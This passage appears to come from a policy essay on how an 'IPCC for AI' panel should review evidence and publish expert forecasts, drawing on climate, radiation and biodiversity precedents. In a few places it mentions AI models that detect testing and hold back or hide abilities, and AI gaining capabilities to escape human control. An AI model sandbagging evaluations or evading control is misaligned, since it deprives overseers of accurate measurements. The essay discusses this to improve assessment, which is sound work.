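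| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| First solution of a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

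The forecast in the last row was by far the least accurate. It comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The question was about problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI model solved one of them less than two years after the survey, and several hundred other open problems soon afterwards. LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

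Forecasters made the same kind of mistake before chatbots were popular. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, as *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports. The actual score was about 50%.

AI's abilities have surprised forecasters much more than its economic effects have. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Todd's own forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

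Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how test scores grow. On many tests, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a low-scoring model may be closer to a high score than it looks.

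### Who came closest

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges prominent predictions more harshly. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts a prediction that comes true late as a failure. Todd is more forgiving about timing. Neither source gives a panel much reason to adopt the forecasts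 of company leaders, who also have money at stake.

The ranking may not last, so a panel that chose its members by their accuracy in 2025 could easily have chosen the wrong group for 2026. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters had previously expected some of the slowest progress, but now expected faster progress than the experts. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

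The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Many of the errors may share one cause, the faster progress since 2024. If so, Calleo's objection to treating related test questions as independent applies, because someone who was right about that trend would look skilled on many questions at once. Most of the published figures are medians, so they don't show whether the experts' ranges were wide enough. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three were on course to end up within the stated range, and the other two were much too low.

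### Scoring the review on the same questions

Literature reviews also make statements about the future, and these should be checked against outcomes in the same way. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every seven months. The trend started from tasks of about 30 minutes and would reach tasks of several hours by 2027 if it continued.

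On May 8, 2026, the research organisation METR published a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the seven-month doubling trend would not have reached that level until about the middle of 2027. The review therefore underestimated the speed of progress, as the experts did, and was off by about a year.

When LEAP's panellists answered in April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute gave them a starting point of 1.5 hours. Extending the seven-month trend from there to the end of December gives 3.4 hours. The experts' median was also 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The typical panellist seems to have simply extended the published trend, in which case the best estimate added almost nothing to the review.

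The review's information on current capabilities was also out of date. In February 2026 it described GPT-5's score of about 25% on FrontierMath as a sign of rapid progress, but the best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The survey forecast of 40%, made about a year before the review, was closer to the state of the art.

The review did acknowledge the limits of the trend, warning that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses and that the test tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination problems of real work. It also used a conditional statement, which can't turn out to be false if its condition fails. That protects the authors, but governments never learn how far to trust them. The LEAP experts gave a number, so anyone can see how far off they were and correct for it next time.

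On these questions, experts' estimates are good enough to publish if the panel dates them, gives ranges and reports how earlier estimates turned out. The experts' estimates were no less accurate than the review's own extrapolation. An official estimate would need frequent updates, because a forecast for 2030 can be out of date within a year.

### A tournament that changed few minds

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are much harder to judge. The most elaborate attempt to collect them was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Over several months, they made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, and those who succeeded earned money.

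The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The idea is that if everybody works hard on the question, each person's best guess about the others' answers is their own honest estimate.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the main results for the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

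| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed" by months of argument, even among the most active participants. If the two groups had disagreed mainly because they knew different facts, sharing those facts should have brought them closer. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

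If a panel pooled these answers, its result would depend on who its members were. A group of superforecasters would put the risk of extinction at less than 1 in 200, and a group of AI experts would put it at about 1 in 30. The AI experts have a better short-run record of predicting how fast AI improves, but that doesn't settle which group to believe, because extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them.

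### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys reach many more experts than a tournament, but respondents spend much less time on each question, so small changes in wording can greatly change their answers. An earlier survey in the series that produced the 2054 estimate asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but the medians were 69 years apart.

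The format of a question can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 750,000 times lower when people had examples of rare events for comparison and answered in odds than when they answered with a percentage. People who answer "5%" to such a question may mean little more than "unlikely, but not impossible". Structured elicitation includes training and precise definitions, which should reduce such effects, but the tournament's participants had plenty of time to think and still disagreed widely.

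LEAP also had a wording problem. Its panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that the panellists had answered a different question, predicting what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as "best matching" the state of AI. Somebody who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most will choose "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid" while giving it no chance of winning the vote.

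Panellists also have to choose the "best matching" of the three scenarios, even if none fits well. If AI can do much of what the rapid scenario describes but can't write a good novel, they may still choose "rapid". The result therefore isn't the probability that the whole description comes true, and it could easily be higher.

The institute responded well. Within weeks, it accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. But even specialists in forecasting had misreported their own question, and such an error would be much harder to correct once governments had quoted the text. A panel should therefore print the exact question next to every estimate.

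### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

- **Past cases:** An insurer can predict accidents from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI, and comparisons with the industrial revolution or the extinction of animals reveal little about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system.
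- **A reliable model:** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.
- **Personal judgement:** Without past cases or a model, the number is a guess. The tournament's participants mostly gave the same kinds of speculative reasons that anyone might give.

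Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show skill at judging rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better if the two answer different sets of questions. Giving both the same questions would reduce this to roughly 100,000, which is still far more than any panel could answer.

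They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because the penalty for calling an event impossible is unlimited if it then happens, while there is almost no penalty for overstating a tiny risk.

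Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to forecasts that will soon be checked against events. Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP report, which collects precise, falsifiable forecasts. Both also contributed to the 2026 AI Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

One reply, which also applies to the ice sheets, is that a government that ignores the risk is in effect assuming it is negligible. That assumption has no better basis in past cases or models than an estimate of 3% does. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments rightly ignore alien invasions without calculating the odds. But many AI researchers are worried about AI, while few scientists are worried about alien invasions. The researchers' concern is weak evidence, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, but it is enough to make it worth asking how large the risk is.

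A panel can also split the question in two. Experts can forecast whether AI will, by a certain date, have the capabilities it would need to escape human control, and the forecast can later be checked. It is much harder to test whether AI would use those capabilities harmfully, though experiments can provide some evidence. The panel could publish a probability for the first part and only the arguments for the second. This would respect most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections and still tell governments how soon the second part might matter.

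The strongest argument from critics of numerical estimates is about legitimacy. A government that restricts companies or citizens has to be able to explain why, and it can't do that just by citing a median expert estimate of 3%. This is a good reason not to base a costly policy on a number alone, but a weaker reason to withhold the number when the panel also publishes its members' reasons and the spread of their estimates.

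AI systems might eventually give panels a cheap second opinion when forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. Governments most need answers to conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of some event. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these.

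### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping numerical estimates but using more than one number. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star seems to be one in three. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

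Lohn calls the lower number Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper one Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. An expert can express both by dividing 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I):

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = 1 − N
- Probability, judging only by the evidence available = C / (C + N)

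| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who admits ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts could both put a risk at 25%, one claiming to know the odds and the other having almost no evidence either way. Lohn argues that policymakers need to know which of these an expert means, and that some of the disagreement about AI risk may come from people answering different questions. In one study, a "concerned" group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. If the sceptics were reporting how much evidence there is and the concerned group how likely the outcome seems, the two groups could disagree less than it appears.

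It's unclear how much of the gap this would explain, since the tournament's participants had months to find out what the others meant. The new numbers are also no easier to justify than the old one. Without past cases or a reliable model, experts have little basis for choosing 0.001 over 0.01 as their certainty of catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection still applies.

The extra numbers also don't determine what a government should do. In the earlier example, a measure is worth its cost only above a probability of 15%. The second expert's Belief is far below that threshold, and the Plausibility is far above it. A government would learn that the experts don't know, which is useful, but it would still have to decide whether to pay for the measure.

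High ignorance at least suggests that research could help. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that some questions about AI's future, unlike a sports game, may involve almost no chance, so someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know most of the answer in advance. Similarly, anyone could see all six sides of Lohn's die by turning it over, although its rolls would still vary.

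Lohn's simplest suggestion, which needs no mathematics, is that policymakers also ask of any risk how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A literature review can answer both questions in words, much as IPCC authors rate their evidence, and a panel could do so even if its members refused to give a probability.

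## Which climate precedents fit a young field

Several groups called for an "IPCC for AI" before governments commissioned either of the AI assessments, but they meant different things by it. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted a body with the IPCC's worldwide membership, scientific leadership and distance from policymaking, but their design principles don't include its best-known feature, government approval of the text. Two of the seven authors argued in a newspaper article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), that researchers rather than diplomats should lead the body, and that it should gather existing science without doing its own research.

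Suleyman and colleagues also wanted the panel to estimate when AI would reach technological milestones, so it would have given best estimates as well as reviewing evidence. The panel would also have protected companies' intellectual property to encourage them to share detailed information. That makes sense where companies hold much of the evidence, but it conflicts with the IPCC's rule that its authors must hand over a copy of any source that isn't public. Three of the proposal's seven authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have run technology companies. In their published summary, the seven don't explain how a panel could accept companies' conditions for sharing data and still avoid the "commercial bias" they warn against.

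Others wanted a wider task or a different host. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a global AI observatory that would also predict AI's effects. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the job to a leading machine learning conference, starting with pilot projects based on lessons from the IPCC.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) was more sceptical. It outlined a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC and similar bodies, but doubted that the commission could build a scientific consensus, because there was too little research on the risks of advanced AI and no established discipline that could resist political pressure as climate science can. It suggested that less official, more nimble panels might suit such a fast-moving technology better.

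The UN had already chosen its model when Velasco and colleagues published their brief for the UN University in December 2025. They endorse the separation of scientific assessment from regulation, which the UN copied from older panels, and the yearly reports, which it did not copy. They add that AI panels need to draw on companies' expertise while managing conflicts of interest, a problem that earlier panels never fully confronted. Velasco heads AI policy at a UN office, so the brief isn't a neutral assessment of the UN's choices.

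### What climate science had that AI research lacks

Whether a precedent transfers depends on what it needed to work. Climate panels benefited from six conditions that AI panels mostly lack.

| Condition | Climate science | AI research | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested theory | Physics gives the rough size of the warming | Trends, but no theory of when a capability will appear | The estimate |
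| Independent lines of evidence | Physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates | Mostly tests of models, which can share the same flaws | Both |
| Peer-reviewed literature | Tens of thousands of articles per IPCC cycle | Many preprints and company documents | The review |
| Open data | Mostly public and academic research | Companies choose which test results to share | Both |
| A stable object of study | Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way in every report | New models replace the ones that researchers studied | The review |
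| Experts without a commercial stake | Mostly academic and public researchers | Many leading experts work for AI companies | The estimate |

A panel can write a literature review without a theory, because it can report that none exists. To make a best estimate without one, it has to extrapolate from trends, and it gets no warning when a trend is about to break. Short-range forecasts about AI have been useful even so. But when two trends conflict, an AI panel often can't explain why and correct for it, as the Charney panel could when its simulations disagreed.

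The lack of independent evidence hurts both designs. The United Nations panel lists several ways in which tests of AI models mislead: a model may have memorised the answers, the test may have become so easy that good models score as well as better ones, or the model may detect that it is being tested and hold back. Ten tests with the same flaw provide little more evidence than one. A review that counted them as robust evidence would overstate what researchers know, and an estimate made by multiplying their results together would be far too confident.

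Researchers can also, at least in principle, gather evidence by examining a model's internal workings, following how people use it after release, and collecting reports of incidents. These methods have different weaknesses from tests. For example, a model that hides an ability in a test may still show it in ordinary use. But they have produced little evidence so far. According to the UN panel, there is no common standard for analysing usage data while protecting privacy, and outsiders can study the internals of closed models only if companies give them deeper access. Developing these methods would probably improve a future best estimate more than another dozen tests would.

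Commercial interests matter more for an expert estimate than for a literature review, because readers can't check a judgement as they can a citation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that AI developers have strong incentives to understate the risks of their systems. They may also have an incentive to overstate capabilities, and company leaders' capability forecasts have been slightly too optimistic. A panel can't correct for both with one rule of thumb, and if it excludes everyone with a stake, it loses many of the people who know the systems best.

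Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that neither the UN panel's report nor its founding documents address its independence from industry. This is slightly overstated, because members must disclose conflicts of interest. But readers learn only that a conflict exists. If a panel published each member's estimate, readers could also see whether members with industry ties give different estimates from the rest.

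### Preprints and company data

The last full IPCC cycle drew on 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. AI panels have to work with a different kind of literature, much of it preprints. The UN panel's section on measuring AI capabilities cites 17 sources, which its reference list identifies as ten preprints, four journal or conference papers, and three web pages of public bodies or a university. Seven of the ten preprints date from 2025 or 2026, and one is the 2026 AI Safety Report, which is itself a review.

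This is only one section of one report, and some of the preprints may since have passed peer review. But a panel that insisted on peer review would have excluded most of the recent evidence on this subject, so the IPCC's priority for peer-reviewed work doesn't transfer well.

The case for relying on peer-reviewed sources is that peer review catches errors, and that a panel without it could end up repeating companies' marketing. The IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers shows what can happen when authors don't check a weak source properly. An AI panel could do more of the checking itself. It could appraise each important preprint before relying on it, publish the appraisal, and ask a second team to repeat the experiments behind its main findings where that is cheap enough.

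Checking is harder when the data belong to a company. The UN panel writes that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", and that the companies under evaluation also largely design the methods. Even a comprehensive review of what these companies publish would cover only what they chose to release. An outside expert giving an estimate would lack the same data, while an insider may know more but not be free to say so.

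Older panels offer little guidance here. The OECD.AI post *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* points out that the IPCC and comparable bodies rely mostly on public and academic research. The workshop report suggests an information sharing and analysis centre, where companies exchange information about threats, as a neutral place to store what they know about risks.

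A panel with access to such a store could adapt the IPCC's rule on unpublished sources. It would keep the data confidential, let a few members without industry ties inspect them, and mark every finding that depends on them. If companies refused to take part, the panel could at least list what it had asked for and who had declined, so readers would know whether a result was missing because nobody had run the test or because nobody would share it.

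### How quickly a report goes out of date

An IPCC report becomes outdated mainly because new research is published. At the growth rate that Ford and colleagues found, the climate literature grows about 2.3-fold in six years, but the physics it describes stays the same. An AI report becomes outdated both because new research is published and because the systems change. If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/7) in t months, or 2^(t/4) using the UN panel's faster figure of four months.

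| Time since the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the 2026 AI Safety Report's lag at publication, at most) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10 months (from the UN panel's first report to its next) | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 years (an IPCC cycle) | About 1,250-fold | About 262,000-fold |

On the slower trend, agents that could complete one-hour tasks at the start of a six-year cycle would complete tasks of about 1,250 hours, or some seven months of full-time work, by its end. This isn't a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and researchers could hardly time people on enough tasks of that length to find out. It does show that an AI panel on the IPCC's timetable would be describing systems that nobody uses any more. Even a yearly report's figures are too low by a factor of three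 or more just before the next report appears.

The IPCC's defenders could reply that this is the wrong standard for judging it. Buck and colleagues, in their working paper for the German institute SWP, write that the IPCC has "a social function of creating a shared basis of reality" as well as synthesising literature. Hundreds of authors and delegates need time to debate and agree on that basis, and a panel that publishes every few months may produce reports that nobody feels bound by.

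Drafting an assessment doesn't have to take years. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 climate scientists worked with an AI assistant on a short assessment of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The work took them less than 47 hours over five weeks, although only a minority had published on the subject. The experiment covered one topic with an established literature, and no government had to agree to the result. The experiment suggests that most of the time in an IPCC cycle goes to covering many topics, reviewing drafts and reaching agreement.

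Delay is a problem for climate policy as well. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* warns that the current dispute over the IPCC's timetable could leave governments without up-to-date science when they next take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement.

An AI panel also doesn't need one timetable for everything. The five-to-seven-year climate cycle doesn't suit AI, but a thorough review every two or three years might work well for research on labour markets, child safety or the effects of laws, which moves at closer to normal academic speed. Figures on capabilities need an update every few months. A panel could publish them with a date and the current trend, so that readers can roughly adjust them.

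### What governments change when they approve a text

Researchers disagree about whether line-by-line approval improves the IPCC's summaries. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, found the summaries as readable as other professionally edited ones. Some, but not all, became more readable during government review and approval. In the summary they followed through every stage, authors made most of the revisions before the final session, responding to written comments by making the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, delegates and authors focused more on policy relevance, the range of examples and the nuances of expert judgement.

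According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, the process often made summaries a bit longer but also clearer. Chris Field, who co-wrote the study, called it "a little jewel", but he had co-chaired an IPCC working group and was partly judging his own work. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which an IPCC author also helped write, is less favorable and suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after rounds of critical comments. Both effects could be real, since revision can make a sentence easier to read while removing some of its content.

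Measures of readability don't show what delegates remove. In March 2023, delegates met to approve the summary of the synthesis report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes how they had to agree which points were the most critical, even though much of the draft came verbatim from earlier reports in the cycle. According to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out.

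Governments sometimes fail to remove a finding they oppose. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a reference in the summary to cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Warming rises almost in proportion to this total, which implies a fixed budget for any temperature limit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the report, says that this was one of the most controversial topics and reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates approved. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapter had heard rumours of resistance and prepared it with this in mind. The finding survived because they could defend it with a chapter full of published research, and because any change to a summary has to be consistent with the full report.

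Line-by-line approval by governments doesn't suit AI assessments yet, because an AI panel would have much less evidence to defend its wording than a climate panel has. If a delegate objected to a sentence about loss of control, the panel could point only to a few experiments and a divided field, and a government could reasonably ask for vaguer wording. Approval would do the most damage where the evidence is weakest. It would be even worse for a best estimate, because a delegate could propose another number and no chapter could show that it was wrong.

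The argument for approval is that governments accept what they have helped to write. *Governmental Approval* quotes a former IPCC chair, who told a climate summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. But the chapter also warns that governments may sometimes make reports less relevant to policy. Approval also does not mean that politicians absorb the contents, since British parliamentarians still underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak.

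AI panels could keep some of this benefit by asking governments to approve the questions instead of the answers, as Pouget and colleagues suggested for their yearly report. A government that had asked for the probability of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 would find it harder to dismiss the panel's answer as irrelevant.

### The report that the United States didn't sign

The 2026 AI Safety Report shows that an assessment can lose a government's backing when governments don't have to approve its text. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The United States, whose Department of Commerce had lent its name to the 2025 edition, commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February. The US government gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether it disliked the content or was withdrawing from international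 agreements in general. China and Britain supported the report.

Under a consensus rule, the United States could have delayed the report until the other countries changed the text. Instead, the report appeared on time, and nobody had to soften it to get another signature. But the lack of a US signature makes this shared account of the risks less valuable, because the US government is best placed to act on it. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and its institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

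The climate record gives little support for the idea that a right of approval would have kept the United States' backing. American delegates approved IPCC summaries for decades, and the country still left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a week before the AI report came out. Approval may produce shared ownership among the officials who take part, but it doesn't bind the next administration.

Governments don't approve the UN panel's text, but Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had deliberately been cautious anyway, according to The National. Tech Policy Press points out that governments also appointed the members, and that the panel has to publish in time for a political meeting whose date it doesn't control. Freedom from line-by-line approval therefore doesn't guarantee blunt findings. The workshop report on risk modelling says that balancing insulation from pressure with broad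 participation is at least as much a political design problem as a technical one.

### Lessons from radiation and biodiversity

The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, is older than the IPCC and in some ways closer to what an AI panel needs. The General Assembly created it in 1955 to assess the sources and effects of ionising radiation. Thirty-one member states nominate its experts, and it reports directly to the Assembly. It leaves rule-making to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses its findings to shape safety standards. Velasco and colleagues attribute its lasting authority to this separation of assessment from rule-making and to stable funding from the UN's regular budget.

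UNSCEAR's narrow remit transfers well to AI. A panel that only had to assess the capabilities and dangers of the most advanced AI could use a small team and wouldn't have to balance them against benefits to farming or education. But many countries care more about those benefits and would see little reason to support a panel that ignored them. Velasco and colleagues say that UNSCEAR also excludes most countries from membership and can be slow to take up new issues. Its findings go to a body that turns them into safety standards, but AI has no international regulator to do this.

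The funding lesson is easier to apply. IPBES, the biodiversity platform, depends on a trust fund and must keep raising money, which may influence its priorities. The UN's AI panel also acknowledges donors in its report. Funding from the UN's regular budget would make it harder for any one government or company to threaten the panel over an unwelcome estimate, but it would limit the panel's size.

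IPBES is a more useful precedent for gathering evidence, because it records dialogues with Indigenous peoples that its assessments can cite. An AI panel could adapt this method for engineers, hospital staff or security teams, who see how AI systems behave in daily use long before a study appears. The method would transfer least well to companies, because participants must approve the record before it can be cited, and a company's lawyers would probably approve only what was harmless to the company. The panel would need to interview people individually and protect their identities.

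*International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends another idea from IPBES, a "conceptual framework" that gives different disciplines a common language. This would be particularly useful for AI, where terms such as "loss of control" or "plausible" mean different things to different experts. A framework can stop experts from unknowingly estimating different things, though it can't replace a tested theory.

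Size and rigour don't guarantee acceptance in any of these models. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected its report, which criticised industrial agriculture and advocated ecological farming methods. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched positions. The assessment had also taken sides on policy, which is a good reason to keep a panel's estimates of risk separate from advice on how to respond.

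### Small panels and labelled weak evidence

The Charney report is an attractive precedent because nine scientists produced a durable estimate after five days together. But they had advantages that an AI panel would lack: they could rely on tested physics, had no company's products to assess, and were advising a single government. Nine AI experts picked by one country would convince few other countries.

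A better model for an international panel may be the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection, which UN agencies set up without going through the General Assembly. Its 15 to 20 experts can meet quickly to assess a new threat such as plastic in the oceans. According to Velasco and colleagues, however, the group's recommendations have to pass through several agencies and carry less weight than a report to the Assembly.

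The UN's AI panel could combine the two designs by asking a small group of members and outside experts to write a thematic brief on a single question, such as whether AI agents will soon be able to pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. That question is narrow enough for a small group to inspect most of the evidence, and readers could soon check the group's estimate against events. A small panel makes much less sense for estimating the overall risk of catastrophe, because the result would depend largely on who was chosen.

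The IPCC's practice of showing a low-confidence sea level projection separately should also work for AI assessments. An AI panel often has one striking experiment, or a result that only one company could produce, and must now either omit it or present it alongside much stronger findings. The panel could instead show such results separately and explain what would make them more convincing.

Evidence about advanced AI varies enough for a "low confidence" label to be informative, despite the objection that almost everything would receive it. For example, the figure of a billion weekly users is much better supported than a claim about how far AI helps someone to build a biological weapon. A harder objection to answer is that an AI panel might lend its authority to a handful of preprints, whereas the IPCC's high sea level figure drew on an ice-sheet model and a structured elicitation. The panel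 should therefore give numbers only where comparable work exists, and otherwise describe the result in words. "Weak evidence" would also be a less misleading label than "low confidence".

These labels become more useful if the panel returns to the same questions each year. In Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who also co-wrote the UN University brief, asks how anyone will know whether AI policy works without comparing risks from year to year. But a test stops measuring progress once every model passes it, and scores can rise quickly. By the UN panel's count, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. When a panel replaces a test, it should report the old and new results side by side for at least one edition, so that readers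 can tell a change in AI from a change in the test.
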